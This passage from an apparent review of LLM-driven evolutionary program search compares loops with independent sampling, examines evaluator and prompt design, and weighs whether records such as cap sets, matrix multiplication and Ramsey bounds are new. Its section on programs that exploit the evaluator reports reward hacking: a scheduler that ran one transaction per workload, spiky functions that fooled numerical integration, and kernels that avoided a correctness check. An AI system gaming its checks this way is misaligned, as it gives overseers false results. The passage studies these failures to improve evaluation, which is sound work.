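On Cloudcast, the ranking depended on the number of runs:

| System | Average score of one run (× 10⁻³) | Best score of 40 runs (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
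| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

EvoX was the worst choice for a single run but the best for 40. If a system's final scores follow a bell curve, the best of 40 runs is on average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, so a system with a low average but a wide spread can overtake a steadier one.

On circle packing, OpenEvolve runs averaged 2.547, little better than the simple grid, while the best of 40 runs reached 2.623. Researchers who ran OpenEvolve only once might conclude that evolution fails on this problem.

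The best run length also varied. On PRISM, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations, but OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 iterations. Many short runs are closer to repeated sampling, since each starts afresh and has little room to build on earlier programs. AdaEvolve's best runs on transaction scheduling needed only 40 iterations, though a flaw in that task's evaluator affected its scores.

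The appendix to *Evolution or Illusion?* plots the best of many independent drafts as a reference line, but the paper leaves it out of the ranking. The same researchers quantified this comparison in their later paper on tokens.

### The same comparison at equal tokens

Oved and colleagues replayed 600 logged runs with the same systems, tasks and model, and recorded how many tokens each run had used at every point, including retries. For the baseline, they drew 8,000 independent drafts per task from the task description alone. They also removed programs that had exploited flaws in the evaluators.

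With the same number of candidates, the loop's best score was on average 9 per cent higher than that of independent drafts. With the same number of tokens, the average lead was 7 per cent. In 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, the loop either led by 5 per cent or less or, in one case, was slightly behind. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it led by 23 to 28 per cent.

Percentages are a poor guide to how far the loop exceeds practical reach, because scores are hard to raise on some tasks and easy on others. A better question is how many more drafts repeated sampling would need to catch up. Oved and colleagues report how much the best independent draft improved when the number of drafts last doubled. If that rate continued and the loop's score stayed where it was, the gaps would close as follows:

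| Task | Lead of the loop at equal tokens | Gain from the last doubling of drafts | Further doublings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 23–28% | 1.37% | 15–18 |
| Circle packing | 1–4% | 0.00% | no end in sight |
| Transaction scheduling | 2–4% | 0.44% | 5–9 |
| Cloudcast | −1–5% | 3.63% | fewer than 2 |
| PRISM | about 0% | 0.38% | about 1 at most |

Matching the Heilbronn results by independent drafting with this model would take fifteen doublings, or more than 30,000 times as many drafts, which is far from practical. The 5 per cent on Cloudcast would take less than four times the budget. These are rough extrapolations, and the true numbers are probably higher because returns from repeated sampling usually diminish.

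The loop's 4 per cent lead on circle packing is large for this problem. Its best packings have a total of about 2.636, so the best independent draft reached about 2.53. That is roughly the value of the simple grid, and doubling the number of drafts no longer improved it. AlphaEvolve set its record on the same problem with an improvement of less than 0.1 per cent. A difference of "5 per cent or less" can therefore be negligible or as large as the gap between an obvious packing and a record.

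The pool of independent drafts limited the comparison to about a fifth of the tokens in the loop's logs. The loop was still improving at that point, so a longer comparison might favour it more. But Oved and colleagues also gave the loop an advantage by letting it use whichever number of runs turned out best for each budget, a number that someone starting a search wouldn't know.

They repeated parts of the experiment with other models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the loop beat independent sampling by 17 to 26 per cent on Heilbronn and by 1 to 7 per cent on circle packing, close to the first results. Only 1,612 of the model's 8,000 independent Heilbronn drafts were valid. Part of the loop's advantage on Heilbronn may be that an edit to a working program is more likely to work than a program written from scratch.

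The results on the three engineering tasks were different with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The loop led by 53 to 59 per cent on Cloudcast, where it had almost no lead with gpt-5-mini, by 15 to 25 per cent on transaction scheduling, and by 6 to 15 per cent on PRISM. Its average lead over these tasks was 30 per cent at equal tokens, and almost the same at equal numbers of candidates. Whether a search is worthwhile therefore depends on the model as well as the task. The loop helps more when a model rarely produces a good program at the first attempt but can improve one it is shown.

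### Whether the elaborate machinery is needed

The loop can be useful even if most of the components around it aren't. *The Little Scientist*, by the independent researcher Travis Smith, is an example in which those components at first appeared to help. Smith built an agent that writes a hypothesis and a numerical prediction, changes the code, runs a test, and reconciles the result with the prediction. When progress stalls, another agent proposes a new way of looking at the problem.

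The task was to find recurring DNA patterns that certain proteins bind to. The agent wrote an algorithm that separated real sequences from shuffled ones better than STREME, a standard tool. The algorithm scored 0.842 to STREME's 0.803, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it ran 11 times faster.

In a preregistered experiment, Smith then compared ten versions of the loop with independent drafts from the same model and prompt. Seven of the ten did not beat the independent drafts. The complete system scored lower than the drafts and used seven to eight times as many tokens. On a separate set of genomic data, the best program from a loop and the best independent draft differed by at most 0.002.

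Smith concludes that automated research of this kind consists of sampling, selection and remixing. But the version with the best score and the best value per token was itself a loop, with a prompt that contained only the problem, the interface and the last attempt. The experiment is therefore evidence against elaborate instructions, but not against showing a model its earlier work. It covers one task and one model, GLM-4.7, and it tests a scripted method of reasoning rather than a population of programs.

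A similar result comes from mathematical proofs, which a checker can accept or reject. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (George Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2026) compares pipelines that search for such proofs. According to Gideoni and colleagues, a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs for open theorems, with budgets of hundreds of dollars per experiment. This extends the evidence on machinery to budgets above $20, but it adds no evidence on repeated sampling, because the simple pipeline also evolves its candidates.

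The best case for sophisticated control comes from *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Its system, CostAda, maintains several populations and chooses which one to develop next. It credits each improvement relative to the cost of the request, and explores less as the money runs out.

They prove that ignoring costs can be disastrous in the worst case. Suppose there are K populations and every request to any of them brings the same improvement, but requests to one population cost c while requests to the others cost κ times as much. A controller that never looks at costs can't identify the cheap population. If the budget is large, its expected share of the best achievable result is at most about

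1/K + 1/κ

With ten populations and a cost ratio of 20, that is 15 per cent. The example is deliberately extreme. Real improvements differ in size, and a controller can learn from them.

CostAda, AdaEvolve and EvoX each had a budget of $1 per run with the model GLM-5 or $5 with GPT-5.4. CostAda had the best average on all eight tasks with both models. On circle packing with GLM-5, it averaged 2.631, compared with 2.562 for AdaEvolve and 2.572 for EvoX. The three systems' best runs were much closer, so most of CostAda's advantage came from avoiding bad runs, which is valuable to someone who can afford only one run.

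These results show that better machinery beats worse machinery on a small budget. The experiment did not include Hill Sampling or independent drafts, so it cannot show whether machinery beats either of them. Each setting also had only three runs, and Oved and colleagues found rankings unreliable with that few, although an advantage across all 16 combinations of task and model is unlikely to be luck.

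Likewise, ShinkaEvolve's filter against near-copies helps within a population, but a search that starts each round from its single best program may not have the problem the filter solves.

### How the results fit together

The table sorts the main comparisons by the ingredient they test.

| Comparison | Held equal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole loop against independent drafts** | | |
| AlphaEvolve's own ablation, two tasks | system and tasks | loop better on both |
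| ShinkaEvolve, nine mathematical problems | money and prompt | loop better on 5, worse on 2 |
| ShinkaEvolve, ALE-Bench LITE | 50 programs per task | loop worse on 8 of 10 |
| Three systems, five tasks, gpt-5-mini | tokens and model | loop far better on Heilbronn, slightly better or equal on most others |
| Three systems, three tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash | tokens and model | loop better on all, by 6–59% |
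| **Seeing earlier candidates, without selection** | | |
| Sequential conditioned sampling, nine problems | money, prompt and model | better on 4, worse on 2 |
| Sequential conditioned sampling, Kaggle | time, hardware and model | matches AIDE in 6 of 10; independent drafts in 2 |
| **Selecting the best program** | | |
| Hill Sampling, three problems | responses and model | better on 2, no difference on 1 |
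| **Machinery on top of a simple loop** | | |
| ShinkaEvolve against sequential conditioned sampling, nine problems | money and prompt | better on 3, worse on 4 |
| Additions to Hill Sampling, one problem | responses and model | no benefit |
| Scientific-method agent, one task | model | worse than a minimal loop |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the word "simple". Gideoni and colleagues and Beck and colleagues argue that simple methods suffice, but their strongest methods are loops in which the generator sees earlier programs. Their results are therefore far stronger evidence against complicated populations than against feedback. The claim that simple baselines are competitive does not extend to independent drafts, which fell well behind in the Kaggle competitions.

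On circle packing and Heilbronn, two geometric problems that recur in several studies, loops beat independent drafts with gpt-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On circle packing, the loop also beat repeated edits to one program with gpt-oss-20b. Solutions to both problems improve through long chains of small numerical refinements, and an evaluator can measure each one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the loop's lead on circle packing is only about 0.15 per cent, because independent drafts from this stronger model already reach a score of 2.632.

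What repeated sampling can find in practice therefore depends on the model, and a loop that is essential with one model may improve only the last decimal places of the result with a better one. None of these studies compared repeated sampling with the loop using one of the strongest models of 2026. Such a model might make the loop unnecessary on today's benchmark problems but useful on harder ones where current models can't improve their own programs.

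At the budgets tested so far, there is little reason to start with anything more complicated than editing the best program, with a few restarts in case the search gets stuck. The argument for keeping a population is that a single line of descent may run out of improvements in longer and harder searches than these. The kissing number problem would test this better than circle packing, which several methods now solve to within a few millionths of each other. Running repeated sampling, Hill Sampling and ShinkaEvolve 40 times each at $20 per run would cost $2,400 per problem. At a hundred times that budget per run, which might be enough to reach the record, it would cost $240,000.

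## How the evaluator and the problem's formulation set the limits

When very different searches stop at the same score, that score may be the best possible. Before a search begins, people decide which objects count as answers, how the evaluator scores them and what information about the problem goes in the prompt. The permitted objects and the scoring rule set the highest possible score for every search, whether it uses the evolutionary loop or independent drafts. The prompt changes the generator's starting distribution, and therefore how much search is needed to get near that score, but it doesn't change the highest possible score itself.

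### Changing the problem instead of the search

Gideoni and colleagues tested this on the uncertainty inequality, where ShinkaEvolve and both of their simple baselines had tied. The problem involves a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each must be zero or negative at the origin and non-negative beyond some distance from it. The two distances can't both be tiny, and the aim is to find a function that makes their product as small as possible.

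In the formulation AlphaEvolve used, the function is a bell curve multiplied by a sum of four fixed polynomials, each with its own coefficient. A candidate program sets only the coefficients. Mathematicians had reached 0.3523 this way, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and the baselines all reached 0.3521. No search within this formulation, however good, can find a function that needs a fifth polynomial.

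Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them so that the higher-degree ones caused fewer numerical problems. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482. Changing the formulation improved the result roughly twenty times as much as searching within the old one had.

The choice of those eight polynomials also limited the 0.3482 result. Georgiev and colleagues built the function from another family of polynomials and had AlphaEvolve choose where the function touches zero, which lowered the value to 0.3216. Mathematicians had already published 0.3283 with that family and have announced 0.3102. AlphaEvolve's 0.3521 was therefore a record only for the four-polynomial formulation of the problem.

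For three other problems, Gideoni and colleagues narrowed the choice of objects instead of widening it:

| Problem | Goal | Restriction | Best value with it | Best value without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles | high | no radius above 0.1 | 2.514 | 2.636 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | high | step function with 10 steps | 0.868 | 0.896 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | low | step function with 10 steps | 0.3824 | 0.3809 |

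A restriction can't raise the highest possible score, so the lower scores were expected. The more informative result is that ShinkaEvolve and the baselines again reached the same scores, apart from a difference of 0.001 on the autocorrelation problem. On the circle problem, however, all three methods are listed at 2.514, while a plain grid of 25 circles with a small one in a gap obeys the restriction and has radii that sum to 2.541. Either 2.514 is a misprint for 2.541, or all three methods missed an obvious packing and their agreement is not evidence of a ceiling.

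On the kissing number problem, the simpler methods found at most 438 spheres and AlphaEvolve found 593, so a shared ceiling can't explain that result either. Here the scoring rule may matter more than the set of permitted objects. An evaluator that only counts valid spheres gives no credit for an arrangement of 593 in which two overlap slightly. Georgiev and colleagues fixed the number of spheres in advance and added up a penalty of 2 − d for every pair whose centres were a distance d < 2 apart. A total of zero means that the spheres fit, and every small reduction in overlap improves the score. They made a similar change to a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, where a score based on distances led to faster and more successful searches than a count of touching pairs.

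### Hints in the prompt

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing gives the best known total, recommends circles of different sizes, suggests placing some in the corners and along the edges, and names SLSQP as a suitable optimiser. The winning program follows this advice, so the search had to combine these elements but did not have to come up with them.

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt and three times with a minimal one that describes only the task and the required code. ShinkaEvolve found its usual best packing in all three runs with the hints and in one of the three without them. This is weak evidence that the hints help, because even if they made no difference, four successes spread at random over six runs would include all three runs with hints one time in five.

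The same advice made the simple baselines worse. The best total from independent drafts fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and the best from sequential conditioned sampling fell from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the prompt to correct the mistakes their own system tended to make.

Another kind of help did work for independent drafts in an earlier version of the study. The prompt included a function that computes the largest possible radii for given centres, and 1,000 drafts were enough to match ShinkaEvolve's best packing. Once the centres are fixed, every condition on the radii is a linear inequality, so standard software can find the best radii exactly. The generator's programs then have to search for 52 numbers instead of 78.

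Beck and colleagues removed both the advice and the starting program from Hill Sampling, leaving only the function's signature and the evaluator's code. This version still reached the same best score on circle packing, but on Erdős's minimum-overlap problem it did worse than every other method in the main comparison. They used different models for the two problems, which may explain the difference.

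The starting program can also mislead the search. On the problem of sums and differences of sets, the starting program considered only integers below 250, and the best result was about 96 per cent of AlphaEvolve's score. Beck and colleagues then removed that program and added a note that good sets have tens of thousands of elements spread over a range of up to millions, and the score rose to 99 per cent. But they also switched to a different model and allowed each program more time, so the note may explain only part of the gain. The time limit is part of the evaluator, and they report that raising it from 5 to 20 seconds brought a particularly large improvement.

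Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve got much better at finding small Nikodym sets after they added one fact to its prompt. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite plane such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. A smaller set leaves out more of the plane's q² points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that leave out on the order of q log q points. After the researchers told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, it eventually found several ways to do so. For q = 10,201, and ignoring constant factors, that is about a million points instead of 94,000.

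Sometimes the generator had to be given a method as well as a target. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every whole number from 1 to n. Its score is the square of its size divided by n, and lower is better. Without expert advice, AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the best known score of 2.6571. It reached 2.6390 after the researchers showed it code for a classical construction called Singer difference sets. They report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the person using it was an expert on the problem.

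An expert's hint is part of the starting prompt, so it also changes what repeated sampling would find. If the loop gets hints and the independent drafts don't, comparing them measures the expert's contribution as well as the loop's.

### Asking the model for a smaller part

People can also change the kind of program the generator has to write. In *ImprovEvolve*, Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026) argue that writing a complete optimiser is too demanding a task for problems with many local optima, because the programs tend to fall back on standard routines that get stuck. Their generator instead writes three functions. One creates a starting arrangement, one improves an existing arrangement, and one randomly disturbs it with a given strength σ.

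Fixed code then combines the functions by basin-hopping, a method chemists use to find stable arrangements of atoms. The method improves an arrangement until it reaches a nearby local optimum, disturbs it randomly, and improves it again, reaching either the same optimum or a new one. The code keeps the new arrangement only if it is at least as good as the old one.

One test was to pack 11 hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon. For each candidate, the code improves ten starting arrangements and picks the best. It then runs 15 rounds of 11 disturbances. In each round, the size of the disturbances, σ, falls from 100, which scatters the hexagons widely, to 0.001, which barely moves them. The evaluator therefore calls the improvement function 175 times before scoring the candidate.

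For comparison, Kravatskiy and colleagues used GigaEvo, the open evolutionary system on which ImprovEvolve runs, to evolve complete optimisers with the same settings and time limits:

| Problem | Goal | Previous record | Complete optimisers | ImprovEvolve | ImprovEvolve with human edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the hexagon around 11 hexagons | low | 3.9249 | 3.9296 | 3.9245 | 3.9245 |
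| Second autocorrelation inequality | high | 0.96102 | 0.9478 | 0.9512 | 0.96258 |

ImprovEvolve also had the better average on both problems over three runs each. The difference is fairly clear for the hexagons but only just statistically significant for the autocorrelation inequality. The program evolved for 11 hexagons set records for 12, 15 and 16 without further evolution, whereas the best complete optimiser produced overlapping hexagons when packing more than 11.

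The record of 0.96258 needed considerable human help. AlphaEvolve had reached 0.96102 with a step function of 50,000 steps. Kravatskiy and colleagues started from this function and edited the evolved program so that it could refine the function to 1.6 million steps. They credit a human expert with realising that a much finer function was necessary. ShinkaEvolve reached 0.868 with ten steps. These results suggest that the permitted number of steps sets much of the limit on this problem, although the optimisation methods also improved.

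Because the improvement function accepts any arrangement, it can also start from the best ones people have found. Kravatskiy and colleagues tried this on spherical codes, which are sets of points on a high-dimensional sphere that should be as far apart as possible. They evolved a version of the function on several problem sizes, tuned it, and ran it on 90 record arrangements from a public catalogue. It improved 53 of them. Counting the other 37 as zero, the average gain was about 0.18 per cent in the measure of how close the nearest points are.

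ImprovEvolve is evidence that the loop gets better results when the work is better divided between people and the generator. It doesn't compare the loop with independent drafts, in which a model could write the same three functions. The five initial drafts from a stronger model were already competitive, so repeated sampling might also do well with this formulation.

### Programs that exploit the evaluator

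A loop raises the score it receives, whether or not the score measures what people want. Oved and colleagues found a clear example in a widely used task about scheduling database transactions. Transactions that need the same data must wait for each other, so their order affects the makespan, the time until all have finished. The score is 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan). The program returns a list for each of three workloads, giving the order in which to run its 100 transactions.

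The evaluator checked that each list was a valid reordering of the transactions it contained. It never checked that the list contained all 100, so a list with only one transaction passed. The best programs from 40 runs of each system made very different use of this:

| System | Transactions scheduled | Makespan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 300 of 300 | 227 | 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | about 255 of 300 | about 200 | 4,973 |
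| AdaEvolve | 3 of 300 | 46 | 21,277 |

AdaEvolve's program ran one transaction from each workload and skipped the other 99. Only EvoX's program did the whole job, and it came last.

The flaw distorted the averages too. AdaEvolve had the highest average score per run, 4,766, compared with 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. But two of its 40 runs found the one-transaction trick. If both scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged only about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last.

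A study with three runs of AdaEvolve would have had only about a one in seven chance of seeing the trick. More search therefore finds more of an evaluator's flaws as well as more good programs. The loop may be especially good at finding this flaw because programs can exploit it gradually. Leaving out a few transactions shortens the schedule, and each further omission can raise the score again. OpenEvolve's program, which left out about 45 transactions in one workload, is an intermediate case.

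Mathematical evaluators can fail in less obvious ways. Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any function for a problem about how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. The evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration, and the search always ended with highly irregular functions that received impossibly high scores. For example, suppose an evaluator estimates the area under a curve from its height at 1,000 points. A function that equals 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else has an area of zero, but the evaluator treats it as 1 throughout. Similarly, a function can break a rule such as "never negative" without being caught if the evaluator tests it only at selected points.

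Georgiev and colleagues would allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width if they tried the problem again. Such functions can't have narrow spikes between the points the evaluator checks. But this restriction can also exclude better solutions. A wider formulation may include them, along with more candidates that the evaluator scores wrongly.

Beck and colleagues saw programs exploit the evaluator in the problem on sums and differences of sets, so they added checks for duplicates, non-integer values and numbers too large for the computer's arithmetic. Numerical details also matter for their circle-packing record, which beats the previous published one by less than a hundred-millionth. Most of their experiments allowed circles to overlap by up to a ten-billionth, but they removed this tolerance for the record. Two rival records they found online failed the strict check, although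 one came out very slightly ahead after they shrank its circles to fit. They warn that at this level of precision, even the order in which a computer adds numbers can decide whether a packing is valid.

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster programs for graphics processors. The company initially reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, but outside users soon found that some of the programs weren't fast at all. Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited the way the evaluation code handled memory, which let some programs avoid the correctness check.

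Such programs score highly because of errors in the measure. The one-transaction program is no better at scheduling, and the irregular functions prove nothing about overlap. People often find these programs surprising, and the generator might never have written them as independent drafts. They could therefore count as exceeding its distribution by the test of practical reach, even though they are not discoveries. For this reason, an unexpected record needs a second check by code that the search has never had access to.

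### Tasks without a cheap, reliable evaluator

Many questions, even in mathematics, have no evaluator that can score thousands of candidates. A computer can check an arrangement of 593 spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions, which is enough to show that 593 is possible, but showing that 594 is impossible would take a proof. The best proven upper limit is 868, and Georgiev and colleagues had no way to use AlphaEvolve to establish strong limits of this type.

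A construction that has to work for infinitely many cases raises a similar problem, since a computer can test only some of them. For Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction of a finite space, Georgiev and colleagues scored each program on many large primes. They then asked Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, to derive and prove a formula for the set's size, and compared the formula with the computed sizes for several primes. For one three-dimensional construction, another system, AlphaProof, turned the argument into a formal proof that a computer could verify completely. The proofs in four and five dimensions were too difficult for AlphaProof, so people checked them by hand. Each of these checks is more reliable than the score used in the search, but none would be practical for every candidate.

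Even a good evaluator gives some ideas useful scores only when they are almost finished. Kravatskiy and colleagues tried to reproduce a published arrangement of 592 spheres in 11 dimensions with Gemini 3 Pro. The model had the text of the original paper but still needed about 20 exchanges, and the intermediate versions produced fewer than 100 valid spheres. The researchers expect that an evolutionary search would have discarded the idea long before it worked.

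A language model can act as the judge when no code can compute a score, and AlphaEvolve allows this for properties such as simplicity. But good candidates are rare. If only one candidate in 100,000 is good, a judge that approves every good candidate and 1 per cent of the bad ones will pass about 1,000 bad candidates for each good one. Asking the same judge again helps only if its mistakes are random. If it consistently approves a certain kind of bad answer, the loop will select that kind and produce more of it. Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable answers from cheap language models among the weaknesses that AlphaEvolve exploited. Random mistakes are also a problem, as the attempts to evolve AI agents will show.

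An experiment with ImprovEvolve suggests how far a model's opinion of a program can be from the program's performance. Kravatskiy and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to make small improvements to the evolved hexagon program, such as changing constants. The edits looked sensible, but the best side length worsened from 3.9245 to 3.9270. In the complete optimiser, the model increased the random noise to help the search escape local optima, and the hexagons ended up overlapping. On the spherical codes, edits by the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered the average gain from 0.075 to 0.062 per cent. A search loses only one candidate to a mistake like this if its evaluator runs the program, but if a model had been the only judge, the loop might have kept the edits and built on them.

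A model's judgement is more useful when a reliable check follows. In the example of 100,000 candidates, the judge is wrong about almost everything it approves, but it reduces the number that people have to examine to 1,000. That may be manageable if the candidates are short programs, but not if they are purported proofs, which take much longer to examine.

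## Whether the solutions found are new

A high score from a sound evaluator shows that a solution works, but somebody may have found it before. A claim that a search has exceeded the model's distribution in the sense of novelty has to meet four conditions:

- The solution beats the best published result.
- Someone can verify it independently of the search.
- It doesn't appear in earlier literature, including papers that the keepers of the record overlooked.
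- Standard software could not have found it with little effort.

The last condition is about how much a new solution is worth. Beating a record means more if many people had tried and failed to break it than if hardly anyone had tried.

### Cap sets, matrices and spheres

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, larger than the previous record of 496. A program can verify the set by checking, for each of its 130,816 pairs of vectors, that the one vector that would bring their sum to zero modulo 3 is not in the set. In dimensions three to seven, FunSearch only matched the best known sizes. The 512-vector set is new even though only 4 of 140 runs found it, a rate at which a repeat of the experiment would need about 24 runs for an even chance of success.

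AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications has a more complicated history. The standard method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method to the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

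Whether 48 was new depends on what the entries are. For ordinary numbers, where xy = yx, Shmuel Winograd already had a method with 48 multiplications in 1968. It uses the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

Each of the 16 entries in the result is a sum of four products and takes two multiplications of bracketed sums, which makes 32 multiplications. The corrections x₁x₂ depend only on a row of the first matrix, and the corrections y₁y₂ only on a column of the second. Each of the four rows and four columns needs two corrections, which adds 16 multiplications for a total of 48. Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46 in 1970.

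However, multiplying out the brackets gives y₂x₂ instead of the required x₂y₂. The two are equal for numbers but generally not for matrices, so Winograd's method fails if the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix. Strassen's method still works, so one can apply it repeatedly to ever smaller blocks. Novikov and colleagues mention the earlier algorithms in a footnote and claim a record only for methods that work recursively. For real and complex numbers, that record had been 49 multiplications for 56 years. Fawzi and colleagues had reached 47, but only for arithmetic with two numbers in which 1 + 1 = 0. For matrices with about a million rows, using 48 multiplications instead of 49 at each of ten levels of recursion reduces the total by 19 per cent.

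AlphaEvolve's evaluator rounded the coefficients to whole or half numbers, so anyone can confirm the method exactly. The method uses complex numbers even when the matrices are real, but in June 2025, a month after the announcement, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic published a version that works in any number system containing one half. The result also does well on the fourth condition, since researchers had worked on such problems for decades with specialised solvers, custom search programs and reinforcement learning. AlphaEvolve improved the best known count for 13 other matrix sizes, but only matched it for 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 matrices.

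AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres for the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions beat a record by Ganzhinov. The computed spheres overlap very slightly, but Georgiev and colleagues explain that if the total overlap is below about 10⁻²⁰, one can prove that an exact arrangement exists nearby. Searches that used less compute fell far short of the old record, so the new one was not easy to find.

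### How often AlphaEvolve beat the record

A few successes are hard to judge without the number of attempts. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, always starting from a simple or random construction. It matched the best known result on about 75 per cent, beat it on about 20 per cent, and did worse on the remaining 5 per cent or so. Many of the matched results are probably optimal and so could not be beaten. But the problems weren't a random sample. Two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, suggested most of the ones that led to discoveries and advised on how to formulate them.

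Both then joined the larger study by Georgiev and colleagues, which covers 67 problems. They report that AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several. They also include the problems where it failed or that they tried only briefly. They acknowledge experts could probably have achieved some of the improvements with traditional methods, but claim an advantage in scale because setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average.

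One geometric problem shows how much AlphaEvolve's results depend on the exact question. The task is to slide n thin triangles over one another so that together they cover as little area as possible. Within five to ten rounds, AlphaEvolve beat a well-known construction by Keich for particular values of n. When the researchers asked for a single readable rule for all n, its programs fell short of Keich's construction, especially for large n. AlphaEvolve produced good results only after the researchers pointed it to that construction, which it then extended to values of n that aren't powers of two.

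### Ramsey numbers and hardness results

In any group of six people, there are three who all know one another or three who are all strangers, but a group of five may have neither. Mathematicians write this as R(3,3) = 6. In general, R(r,s) is the smallest n such that every graph with n points contains r points all connected to one another or s points with no connections among them. One graph with 60 points and neither pattern for r = 3 and s = 13 is enough to prove that R(3,13) is at least 61.

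*Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve raised nine such lower bounds. Five rose by one: R(3,13) to 61, R(3,18) to 100, R(4,13) to 139, R(4,14) to 148 and R(4,15) to 159. The other four, R(4,16), R(4,18), R(4,19) and R(4,20), rose by between three and six. The researchers published the graphs, so anyone can check whether they contain forbidden patterns.

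The larger gains aren't necessarily more impressive. The old bound for R(4,18) came from combining bounds on other Ramsey numbers, not from a search for a suitable graph. The old bound for R(3,18) came from a 2006 computer search, so improving it by one may have been harder than improving the R(4,18) bound by four.

The programs that found the graphs are partly familiar. For R(4,13), where AlphaEvolve improved the bound, the program starts from the same algebraic graphs that Exoo and Tatarevic used in 2015, then improves them differently. For R(4,10), AlphaEvolve only matched the old bound, but Nagda and colleagues found no earlier description of the program's search strategy. Each program seems to work only for its own Ramsey number, even when run for a long time.

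In 2025, the same three researchers had also used AlphaEvolve in work on the hardness of approximation. For some problems, such as finding the shortest round trip through many cities, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within a certain percentage of the best one, unless a widely believed conjecture is false. Proofs of such limits often use a gadget, a small structure that translates one problem into another. A better gadget gives a stronger limit, and a computer can check the gadget. AlphaEvolve found new gadgets for the round-trip problem and for dividing a graph into groups, which led to stronger theorems. But Nagda and colleagues write that designing proofs in which such a search could help took considerable human effort.

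### Records with little competition

A Zarankiewicz number is the largest number of ones that fit in a grid of zeros and ones under a restriction. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) studied the version in which no three rows and three columns may have ones at all nine of their crossings. They ran OpenEvolve with a mixture of Gemini and Claude models on 51 grid sizes, for less than $30 per grid size.

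The search settled the maximum number of ones for three grid sizes: 116 for 11 rows and 21 columns, 121 for 11 rows and 22 columns, and 132 for 12 rows and 22 columns. Mathematicians had already proved that no more would fit, and the search found new grids that hold this many.

For 41 other sizes, the search produced lower bounds, and Bhan and colleagues know of no earlier explicit ones. Setting a first bound is easier than improving an existing one, and these values may be well below the true maximum. On seven sizes where the maximum is known, the search reached it in only four. If the open cases are similar, the search fell short on many of them. Existing software that tests logical conditions had already solved smaller grids, but the researchers compared their values with published bounds rather than with a new run of such software.

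Packomania, a website that collects the best known packings, provides a clearer case of weak records. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reports breaking ten of its records with the model Claude Fable 5.1, at a cost of $27.72. The task is the familiar circle-packing problem, but with 101 to 114 circles. Packomania accepted all ten packings, which beat the old values by 2.4 to 5.4 per cent, very large margins for a packing problem.

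However, the simple program that Sander started from had beaten all ten records before the language model changed anything. Over all the sizes he tried, that program accounts for about three quarters of the total gain. The model's changes added the rest, mostly in the first five rounds.

The old records show that there had been little competition. Every packing leaves gaps, and adding a tiny circle in a gap turns a packing of 101 circles into one of 102 with a slightly larger sum of radii, so the record for 102 circles should never be below the record for 101. Yet Packomania listed 5.164 for 101 circles and 5.055 for 102, and its values for 103, 105 and 106 circles were also below 5.164. On the much-studied problems with 26 and 32 circles, Sander matched or nearly matched the records but didn't beat them.

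### What other people and standard software achieved

AlphaEvolve packed 11 hexagons into a larger hexagon with a side of 3.9301, down from the previous record of 3.9434. According to Kravatskiy and colleagues, Berthold and colleagues (2026) then wrote the task as a system of equations and inequalities and reached 3.9249 using general-purpose optimisation software such as FICO Xpress and SCIP, which contains no language model. The same approach narrowly beat AlphaEvolve's packing of 12 hexagons. AlphaEvolve's packings were new when Novikov and colleagues published them, but they don't meet the fourth condition, except to the extent that setting up such software takes expertise.

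ImprovEvolve, which evolves separate functions for improving and disturbing an arrangement, later did slightly better than the solvers. It beat them by between 0.0001 and 0.0004 for 11, 12, 15 and 16 hexagons. For 14 hexagons, it did worse than the solvers until a person edited the program, after which it matched them.

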